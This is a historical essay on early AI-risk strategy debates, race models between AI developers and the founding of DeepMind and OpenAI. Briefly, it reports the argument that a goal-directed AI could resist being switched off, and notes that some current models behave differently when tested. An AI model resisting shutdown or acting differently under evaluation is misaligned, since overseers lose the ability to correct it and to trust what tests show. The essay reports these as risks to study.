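Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that nobody present knew anything about bombs, and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. Amodei's point is a serious problem for the argument from high stakes, because if early work is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, its expected benefit is zero however terrible the disaster would be.

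A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out three objections to the institute's case:

1. A "Friendly" AGI would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes.
2. The institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries the action out, while a tool shows its results to a person, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car.
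3. The institute's theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. Otherwise people would first have much better AI tools, which would make the earlier theory useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky concluded that the institute might be increasing the risk by encouraging people to build agents. He thought a tool would be much safer and could help researchers solve the remaining safety problems by experiment.

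Tallinn had already pointed out in the emails after the phone call that someone could turn a tool into an agent by attaching a simple program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and then took that action. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought anyone reckless enough to turn it into an agent would also ignore Friendly AI theory, so the world would need security measures instead.

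Competition makes the difficulty worse. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, cites automated trading, where firms profit by acting faster than any person could approve each trade. A group that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. AI companies first sold chatbots that answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but then competed to sell agents. Keeping AI as a tool would therefore have required the groups to coordinate.

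Karnofsky also doubted that the institute could do the job. It had published little, had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to set money aside for better organisations that might appear later. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he said the institute was already making comprehensive changes.

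### A private project or a public field

In October 2013, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss the strategy of the institute, by then called MIRI. According to the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly aim to build its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or produce research for everyone to use.

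Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of making an unknown AGI project's system safe by bringing it results 30 years later. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the start. They did not have to belong to MIRI, but they would need to care far more about safety than any existing project did.

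Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did in advance, the later in a project builders could add safety measures. Building in safety from the start would take less research but much more work to persuade the builders. The value of published research depends heavily on how late builders can add safety. If they can add it late, a paper may help even a lab that gave the subject no thought at first; otherwise, it helps only those who already want to use it and are willing to design their system around it.

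Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed "to become a field like string theory", with many excellent academics working independently. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning to build an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that only 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing all of it would therefore give careless groups much of what they needed. This is an extreme case of the entanglement between safety and capability that Blomquist and colleagues later described.

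Neither plan was complete. A private project would have to finish before the rest of the world, and Muehlhauser agreed it was reasonable to ask how a non-profit could do that. A public field would need some way to stop people from using its results too soon. Karnofsky's answer was a hypothesis that people had sometimes agreed not to use a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often after a government took control of it. He said it would be good to look for historical examples.

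They also disagreed about how easy it was to rally people behind safety. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy and Yudkowsky thought it was hard, according to the summary that all five approved and MIRI (2014) published with the transcript. Yudkowsky believed that MIRI had to solve at least half of a problem before academics could take it on. Steinhardt and Amodei thought describing a problem in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to make problems precise. In a later conversation, also summarised by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt advised presenting safety as a matter of avoiding unacceptable errors in software that people increasingly rely on. The AAAI panel had recommended something similar.

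Part of the dispute was technical. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust, and doubted that logical methods would scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky objected that a system's good behaviour in 10,000 tests is little evidence of how it will behave in new conditions, and that becoming superintelligent would change the conditions drastically. Steinhardt's doubts about logical methods have held up so far, since today's most capable models come from statistical learning. Yudkowsky's objection also still applies, because some of these models behave differently when they are being tested.

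### Proposals that need groups to act together

Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued at the start of their survey that nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must prevent the unsafe ones from doing serious harm. On this view, one group's care is not enough to protect the world, which makes coordination hard to avoid.

Many of the proposals they reviewed concern the design of a single system. The table lists the proposals that would need several groups, or whole countries, to act together.

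| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Experts assess AGI projects, as ethics boards assess medical research, and can restrict or ban them | Nobody can draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI |
| Treaty | States regulate or suspend research once an expert body finds reasonable cause for concern | A single country outside the treaty could cause a catastrophe |
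| Public funding | Governments pay for safe AGI projects instead of regulating | Other projects remain free to be unsafe |
| Differential progress | Funders and regulators speed up safety work and hold back riskier research | People often can't tell which research is which |
| Surveillance | Governments search for secret projects, perhaps using machines that report only violations | It threatens privacy and would meet strong political resistance |
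| Relinquishment | Countries give up AGI research or stop making faster chips | No country has permanently given up a technology with so many uses |

Differential progress, which meant advancing safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones, depended on uncertain judgements. Better computer networks might make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to take over, or might make the world safer if engineers also made the networks harder to attack. The writer Gwern Branwen had pointed out that chip factories are few, expensive and hard to hide, which would make hardware easier to restrict. But Anthony Berglas, who had proposed limits on computing power, later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed such limits could work.

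The survey also covered the economist James Miller's argument that developers in a race to build AGI would each take more risks as their number grew, because each would reason that if it didn't take a risk, somebody else would. A race between nuclear powers could be worse, because a country that believed it was losing might attack first. Countries might also expect one another to break any treaty, because secret AGI projects would be hard to detect.

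Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment as unworkable. They considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, so they generally supported regulation, although they did not know which form would work best. They warned that rules might fail if the people building AI privately thought the danger was exaggerated, so it might be necessary to convince researchers as well as governments.

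### Puerto Rico and the first large grants

Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, in 2014. In January 2015 it brought researchers from universities and companies to a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. The signatories, eventually thousands of people, called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". An accompanying document listed problems that researchers could already work on, including verification, security and human control.

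The letter asked only for research, so people who disagreed about when AGI would arrive could all sign it. It did not commit any lab to slowing down or sharing anything with a competitor. FLI later turned to cooperation between developers in its Asilomar principles of 2017. The signatures are therefore good evidence that safety had become a respectable subject, but not that anyone would give up an advantage for it.

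Elon Musk soon gave $10 million for safety research through FLI, according to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), which FLI published that December. In July 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Unlike the parent organisation Legg had proposed in 2009, which would have funded AGI teams, FLI mostly paid people to study safety. Its grants added to the research available to everyone but gave FLI no leverage over companies building AI with their own money.

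### Disagreement at NIPS

In December 2015 some of the field's leading researchers debated the subject at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, also thought AGI was too distant to spend time on. Both spoke of another "AI winter", a long period in which research stalls, but none has come since.

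Another of LeCun's reasons for calm was that AI would lack the drives that make people harm one another, and he saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described the standard reply, from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A machine with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it could resist being switched off even without such an instinct. This reply assumes that the machine plans ahead and understands that someone might switch it off, which no system of 2015 could do in any general way.

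Shane Legg, by then at DeepMind, disagreed. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", and argued that researchers should prepare for such a large change before they needed the answers. Ng said he was glad other people studied the ethics of AI, though he did not want to spend his own time on it.

Conn judged that the speakers disagreed more about when to start safety work than whether to do it. FLI had an interest in that conclusion, but Ng's remark supports it. The timing still mattered, because a company that accepts the need for safety work but expects AGI to be very far off has no reason to fund that work now or to adjust its plans to suit its rivals.

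### What later institutions owe to these debates

Several safety institutions resemble ideas from these years. In some cases documents or the founders' careers show a connection, while in others the institution merely came after the idea.

The clearest case is Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which commissions regular reports on the effects of AI. Horvitz, who started the study, writes in Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that it "has its roots" in the AAAI panel. The 2015 open letter also mentions the panel as an earlier result of the same concerns.

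During the funders' debate in 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky that the world needed many more research groups concerned with safety, and that he knew of only two to five. He acted on this view by co-founding two more centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge in 2012 and FLI in 2014.

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that existential risk was on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy contributed to FLI's 2015 grants, and in 2016 it became the main early funder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. The centre fits the kind of academic field Karnofsky had urged on MIRI. He helped run Open Philanthropy, so his arguments probably affected where its money went, but they don't explain why Russell wanted a centre.

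Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, before the AAAI panel or GiveWell's interest, so its work did not originate in these debates. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that MIRI could concentrate on technical research partly because the institute and others had taken over work on strategy.

The evidence for the preference for published research is weaker. Muehlhauser wanted technical papers partly because they got more attention from academics, but university researchers would have published their work anyway. The 2013 conversation also didn't settle the matter for MIRI, which announced in 2018 that it would keep most results from its new research private by default.

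The origins of safety bodies outside the labs are the least documented. Hibbard's inspectors and the review boards in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey look like forerunners of METR, a non-profit that tests AI companies' models, but the resemblance does not show that anyone copied them. There is a personal connection through Paul Christiano, whose mathematical work from a 2012 MIRI workshop came up in the strategy conversation and who later founded the research centre from which METR grew.

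## 2013 to 2019: Theories of racing and cooperation

In October 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned arguments about racing, such as James Miller's, into a mathematical model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, they asked what makes a race to build the first powerful AI more likely to end in disaster. They found, as they expected, that hostility between teams raised the risk and that adding teams usually did. To their surprise, knowing more about the teams' abilities could raise it too.

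### The race model

The race has five steps:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI. This is a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score finishes first and wins.
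4. The winner's AI works as it should with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.
5. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

The number *e* is a team's "enmity" towards its rivals, meaning how much it loses if one of them wins safely. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

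Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer of them. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and takes every precaution, so it scores −0.3. Team B has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.6, so it scores −0.1 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. How often this happens depends on *m*. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities differ by at most 0.1 but matters little if they can differ by 10.

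Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew their staff and money but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it.

The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

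- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning gives it *s* points on average and losing to a rival gives it *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/*m*.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *m*/(*n* × *e*). If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

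When *m* = 1 and enmity is full (*e* = 1), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.25, two teams take every precaution and five teams run a 20% risk.

Here *n* and *e* affect the risk only through their product, so halving the number of teams helps as much as halving their enmity. With *m* = 1, four teams at full enmity run a 75% risk, and either change would cut it to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues recommended both, suggesting that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They thought these closer ties might let teams agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium allows. Their model doesn't show how anyone would enforce such an agreement.

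### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by dropping precautions, because it seldom wins and its precautions only matter if it does. Stronger teams expect this and drop some of their own too. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is its capability divided by *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams with *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.25, a team that knows its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.8 times that capability. A middling team, with a capability of 0.5, chooses 0.4, and the most capable team possible chooses 0.8. If neither team knew anything about capabilities, both would choose 1. When each team knows its own capability, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 47%, and each team's expected score falls from 0.875 points to 0.47.

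If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap in capability between it and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. If the leader's safety is *s* and the gap is *d*, the runner-up can expect just under *s* − *d* points by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by staying behind. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *d* is less than *se*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*. With *e* = 0.25 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. With the same *e* and a gap of 0.25 or more, it can be completely safe.

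The table shows the risk of disaster that the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give for *m* = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams do know their own capabilities, revealing them is safer at low enmity, but privacy can be safer at high enmity. If *m* rises to 2, two teams at full enmity run a 33% risk of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk when both know everything. This is because a disaster is likely under privacy only if the winner is weak, which means that every team must be weak, whereas with public capabilities it is likely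 whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

The same reasoning explains why more teams, which usually make a race more dangerous, can sometimes make it safer. With private capabilities, *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With *m* = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks with safety.

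Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to control what teams know. They suggested encouraging secrecy where capability or enmity is high, but acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement might need.

### What the results depend on

The finding about public knowledge relies heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, the smallest cut in safety can decide a close race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead modelled a race between two states in which a better score makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They called a race more "decisive" the more a small lead improved a state's odds of winning.

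In their illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead of 0.1 gives at least about a 65% chance of winning. When a lead matters less, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close have less reason to cut corners. Complete ignorance is still never riskier than private knowledge. AI research involves a lot of luck, so the 2013 result is a weak argument for keeping progress secret from rivals.

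Both models also assume that players who don't know the capabilities still know the true odds, whereas real competitors often guess wrongly. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up its own force quickly, and when it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In both cases, a false belief about a rival encouraged a race that accurate information might have slowed, though neither case measures how far a competitor cut safety.

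Another assumption of the 2013 model is that only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. In practice the losers also test and release dangerous technology. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, the states in their model took fewer precautions, because each relied partly on the other's. This is the public-good problem again, and it suggests the 2013 model may understate the danger when several companies sell similar systems at once.

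Later models also differ on whether close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, bitter rivals ran a greater risk when the gap between them was large. If so, helping a slower group catch up could make some races safer.

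The most important assumption is the level of enmity (*e*), which is the harm from a rival's success as a share of the harm from a disaster. A team that thought a disaster 100 times worse than coming second would have an *e* of 0.01. If no team knew any team's capability and *m* were 1, up to 100 such teams would all choose complete safety. The high risks in the model therefore come from teams that consider losing almost as bad as a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a related argument to show that two rival states could each benefit from a shared pause.

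Fear of disaster does not always remove the risk, though. When each team knows only its own capability and *m* is 1, the risk for two teams falls only to about 33% as enmity approaches zero, because a team that takes more precautions may lose the race to a weaker team that takes fewer. People who say that a responsible lab must stay at the front make the same argument. In the model, the argument is sound for each team separately, but every team would be better off if all of them took more precautions.

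Finally, the teams in the model agree about how dangerous their work is and calculate accordingly. Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed widely about the danger, and a team that sees little danger will take few precautions, however friendly it is. People also don't always respond to the size of a risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of volunteers played the race game. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices, but they were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so.

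### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom, one of the model's three authors, considered the wider question of what happens when developers publish their code and scientific ideas as they go. Goertzel and Pitt had answered that question largely by intuition. Bostrom distinguished the problem of making an advanced AI do what its designers intend from the problem of making sure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

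He expected openness to make the final stage of a race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in data and computing power, and more developers can get near the front. This has two bad effects on safety:

- A leader can't afford to pause. Suppose the last part of a safety method can only be built once the rest of the AI works, and takes six months. In a close race, a developer that stops to do this work gives up its lead, possibly to somebody less careful.
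- A leader can't afford a safe system that performs worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it.

Openness might also speed up AI research more than safety research. Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would help them less than other AI researchers, and they would have less time to finish their work.

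Bostrom, however, suggested that the outside criticism Goertzel and Pitt valued might help safety work more than capabilities research. A team soon finds out if its AI can't do a task, but it can fool itself for much longer about whether the AI is safe. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, since they have less to gain from improving a company's product.

The political argument for openness is that it makes AGI harder for a few people to control. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that many people feared such a concentration of power, and that safety researchers disagreed about how open AI research should be. Bostrom agreed that openness made a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. He was less convinced by Goertzel and Pitt's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check, because developers who share code are likely to build similar systems,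 which may all have the same flaw.

Openness could also reduce the enmity that drives a race. A developer that expects to share in the benefits even if it comes second has less reason to hurry. But this works only if developers believe their rivals' promises to share, and Bostrom saw a dilemma in making those promises credible. Publishing early research does little harm, because it would have spread anyway before the final stage of a race, so a lab might plan to be open at first and secretive later. However, its promise to share is not credible if it can become secretive whenever it likes.

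His conclusions therefore depend on what a lab is open about. He favoured publishing an organisation's goals and how it is run, since this may build trust and reveals little that helps a rival develop AI. He also thought developers should share safety techniques, as long as this did not give away too much else. That condition is hard to meet because safety and capabilities are entangled, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists faster progress in capabilities among the risks of joint safety research.

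He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, but the 2013 model suggested that it could also make a race worse. Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) finds that a lab's warning about a dangerous ability may prompt a competitor to speed up, while a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

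Bostrom also listed ways to give developers a stake in one another's success, such as owning shares in each other or running joint research ventures. A neutral third party that the developers trusted could monitor each one's progress and help them coordinate at important moments.

### Why companies may do too little

The 2013 model covered racers of any kind. In 2019 Askell and colleagues applied the idea of a race to companies, and gave several reasons why customers, courts and regulators may not make AI developers careful enough.

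One reason is that developers can misjudge the danger. Nobody can test a complex neural network on every possible input, and researchers understand its decisions poorly. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it would be liable for any harm. Regulators have the same difficulty, so their rules may be too strict or too lenient. If a country does write good rules, companies may move elsewhere.

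Courts can make a company pay only what it has. If a company worth $1 billion causes others $100 billion of damage, it can lose at most 1% of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against the worst accidents. Customers usually learn which products are unsafe by watching them fail, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues added that if AI advanced suddenly, one company might gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could respond.

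Facial recognition was their example of a product that can harm people who aren't customers. Microsoft had warned that people could use it to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and asked for regulation requiring every company to invest in safeguards.

Competition adds to these problems, as in the race model. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being first to market, don't keep lowering their safety standards until they are worthless. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers had set a minimum that society could accept. On this account, competition is dangerous mainly where outside pressure is weak, so outside rules naturally complement cooperation between companies.

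Cooperation between competitors is not always good for everyone else. Companies in a price war would all prefer to stop, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. This is one reason to limit cooperation to safety.

### Five factors and four strategies

To find out what would help, Askell and colleagues wrote down the choice facing one company. It gets *a* if both companies are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful itself when

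*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five letters gives a way to make cooperation more likely.

| Factor | Change that helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | A rival lets outsiders see how it tests its systems |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for systems from a careful industry |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A company that is careful alone loses fewer sales |
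| Low advantage | *c* falls | Courts or regulators punish a company that cuts corners |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Both companies come to see a reckless race as more dangerous |

In the stag hunt described at the start, a lab needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would cooperate. Changing any one of the four payoffs by half a point can lower that threshold to one half. Small improvements can therefore lead labs to cooperate when they are already close to trusting each other.

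The factors also affect one another. A company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and distrust is reciprocated in the same way. A close race makes cooperation harder, since each company has more to gain by getting ahead and knows that its rival does too.

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies:

1. Correct mistaken beliefs. Some developers may think that safety problems are unimportant, or that their interests conflict more than they do. Public statements of shared concern help each side know what the other thinks.
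2. Work together on research. Companies could develop methods to verify how AI systems behave, build shared datasets for safety research, and design defences against fake images and recordings. They would also get to know one another's people and plans.
3. Open development to scrutiny. A company could explain its decisions about what to release, invite visitors to its lab, or pay outsiders to find faults. It could do this a step at a time, so that neither side risks much before the other has responded.
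4. Reward high standards. Besides praise, money and law, one possible reward is early access to the newest computing equipment.

The paper does not test these proposals experimentally, and its best evidence comes from other industries. It compares voluntary schemes and reports that experts generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, more successful than Responsible Care, a programme run by chemical companies. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. If that is right, promises between AI companies will need an outside body that can punish companies for breaking them.

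The third strategy need not conflict with the 2013 finding that rivals may be safer knowing less. That finding concerns how far a company's research has got, while trust depends mostly on how careful the company is being. In practice, it is difficult for a company to show its care without revealing its progress, because a visitor who reads the safety tests of an unreleased model also learns what the model can do. This is a reason to show such records to a neutral body before showing them to a competitor, as Bostrom's third party would allow.

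### Does safety slow a company down?

All these theories assume that precautions put a developer at a disadvantage in the race. One reader of *Racing to the Precipice* questioned this in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, arguing that teams would need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. Askell and colleagues also expected customers to generally value safer systems more.

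The objection weakens the model but does not overturn it. Suppose the first 60% of precautions do not slow a team down overall, but the rest do. Every team will then choose a safety level of at least 0.6. With *m* = 1 and full enmity, the risk for five teams falls from 80% to 40%, which is still very high. Askell and colleagues need only assume that, beyond some point, money spent on safety does less for a company's speed than money spent elsewhere. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.95 would likewise limit the risk, to at most 5%.

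Customers also reward reliability more than precautions against rare catastrophes, because they notice every day whether a system is reliable but can't easily see whether a developer has taken those precautions. Commercial pressure could therefore make AI much more dependable in ordinary use while doing little to reduce the gravest risks.

The value of being first is also uncertain. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. Askell and colleagues cited studies arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and said their own analysis covered more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubted that AI development has a finishing line. If companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, no single moment decides the outcome. Each company still has a reason to hurry while its rivals are close, but less reason to give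 up safety for speed if it has a long lead.

Theories of racing may encourage the behaviour they warn about. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, and pointed out that employees at technology companies had shown how much they cared about the effects of their work. They also warned that describing companies this way can help make it true. In their formula, a lab that comes to expect the worst of its rivals has a lower *p*, and may cut corners when it otherwise would not.

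## 2014 to 2021: Labs founded on safety promises

While theorists modelled competition between hypothetical teams, people influenced by the early arguments about AGI were founding labs. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of the AI company DeepMind, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. DeepMind's leader hoped to avoid a race by bringing the best researchers into one project. OpenAI's founders thought a single dominant project was itself a danger, and Anthropic's founders hoped to improve the whole industry by example.

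### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis found their main investor, Peter Thiel, at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Thiel was an odd backer for a cautious project because, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article from The Economist's magazine *1843*, he had told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. The article says he supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million.

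Hassabis wanted one team to build AGI. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's history, quotes a passage in which Hassabis imagines elite scientists working in seclusion on safe superintelligence, rather like the Manhattan Project. A single team would remove the need for coordination between groups, but the best people would all have to join and trust whoever was in charge.

The project also needed far more money than Thiel would provide. Facebook and Elon Musk both tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could supply enough computing power. Google paid about £400 million in January 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of its AI. Suleyman had pushed hardest for the board.

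Three years later, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. A secret board may give managers good advice, but it can't reassure rivals, who have no way to tell whether it has any influence.

The board met at least once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who heard DeepMind's plans and then helped launch a competitor. According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. Theorists later recommended this kind of openness as a way to build trust, but DeepMind had shared its plans with people who were free to compete with it.

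DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more independence, perhaps through a partial spin-off or a legal structure designed for non-profits. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be executives at Google, the owner whose power DeepMind's founders had wanted to check.

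### OpenAI's case for wide access

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he told Musk that the safest future seemed to be a distributed one, in which AI gave power to individuals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the May email and other messages that became public through Musk's later lawsuit. The messages also describe Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

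Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It also wanted to become a leading lab that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. OpenAI originally wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in a text that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

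Wide access is a sensible answer to the danger that a few people will use AGI to rule everyone else. It does little about an AGI that nobody can control, and it may make that danger worse by helping more developers get close to the leaders, as Bostrom argued. Hassabis's single project could take its time over safety, but everybody else would depend on the good intentions of the people running it. OpenAI's founders did not fully trust one another with that power either. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they did not want a structure that would let him become a dictator.

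DeepMind and OpenAI both feared a careless race, but their first dealings were a fight over staff. Before OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits to try to kill the project.

OpenAI's plan also depended on donors, who had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI said it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others while it was purely a non-profit (Fortune, 2024). Musk wrote in an email that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. It later said the cap removed the incentive to risk releasing something catastrophic in pursuit of unlimited profit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

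OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the deletion to the restructuring into a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces it to a 2024 revision that cut the statement to one sentence. The deletion doesn't prove that OpenAI does less safety work, and the company still names safe systems as a goal. But OpenAI had offered its freedom from financial pressure as a reason to trust it, and that reason no longer applies.

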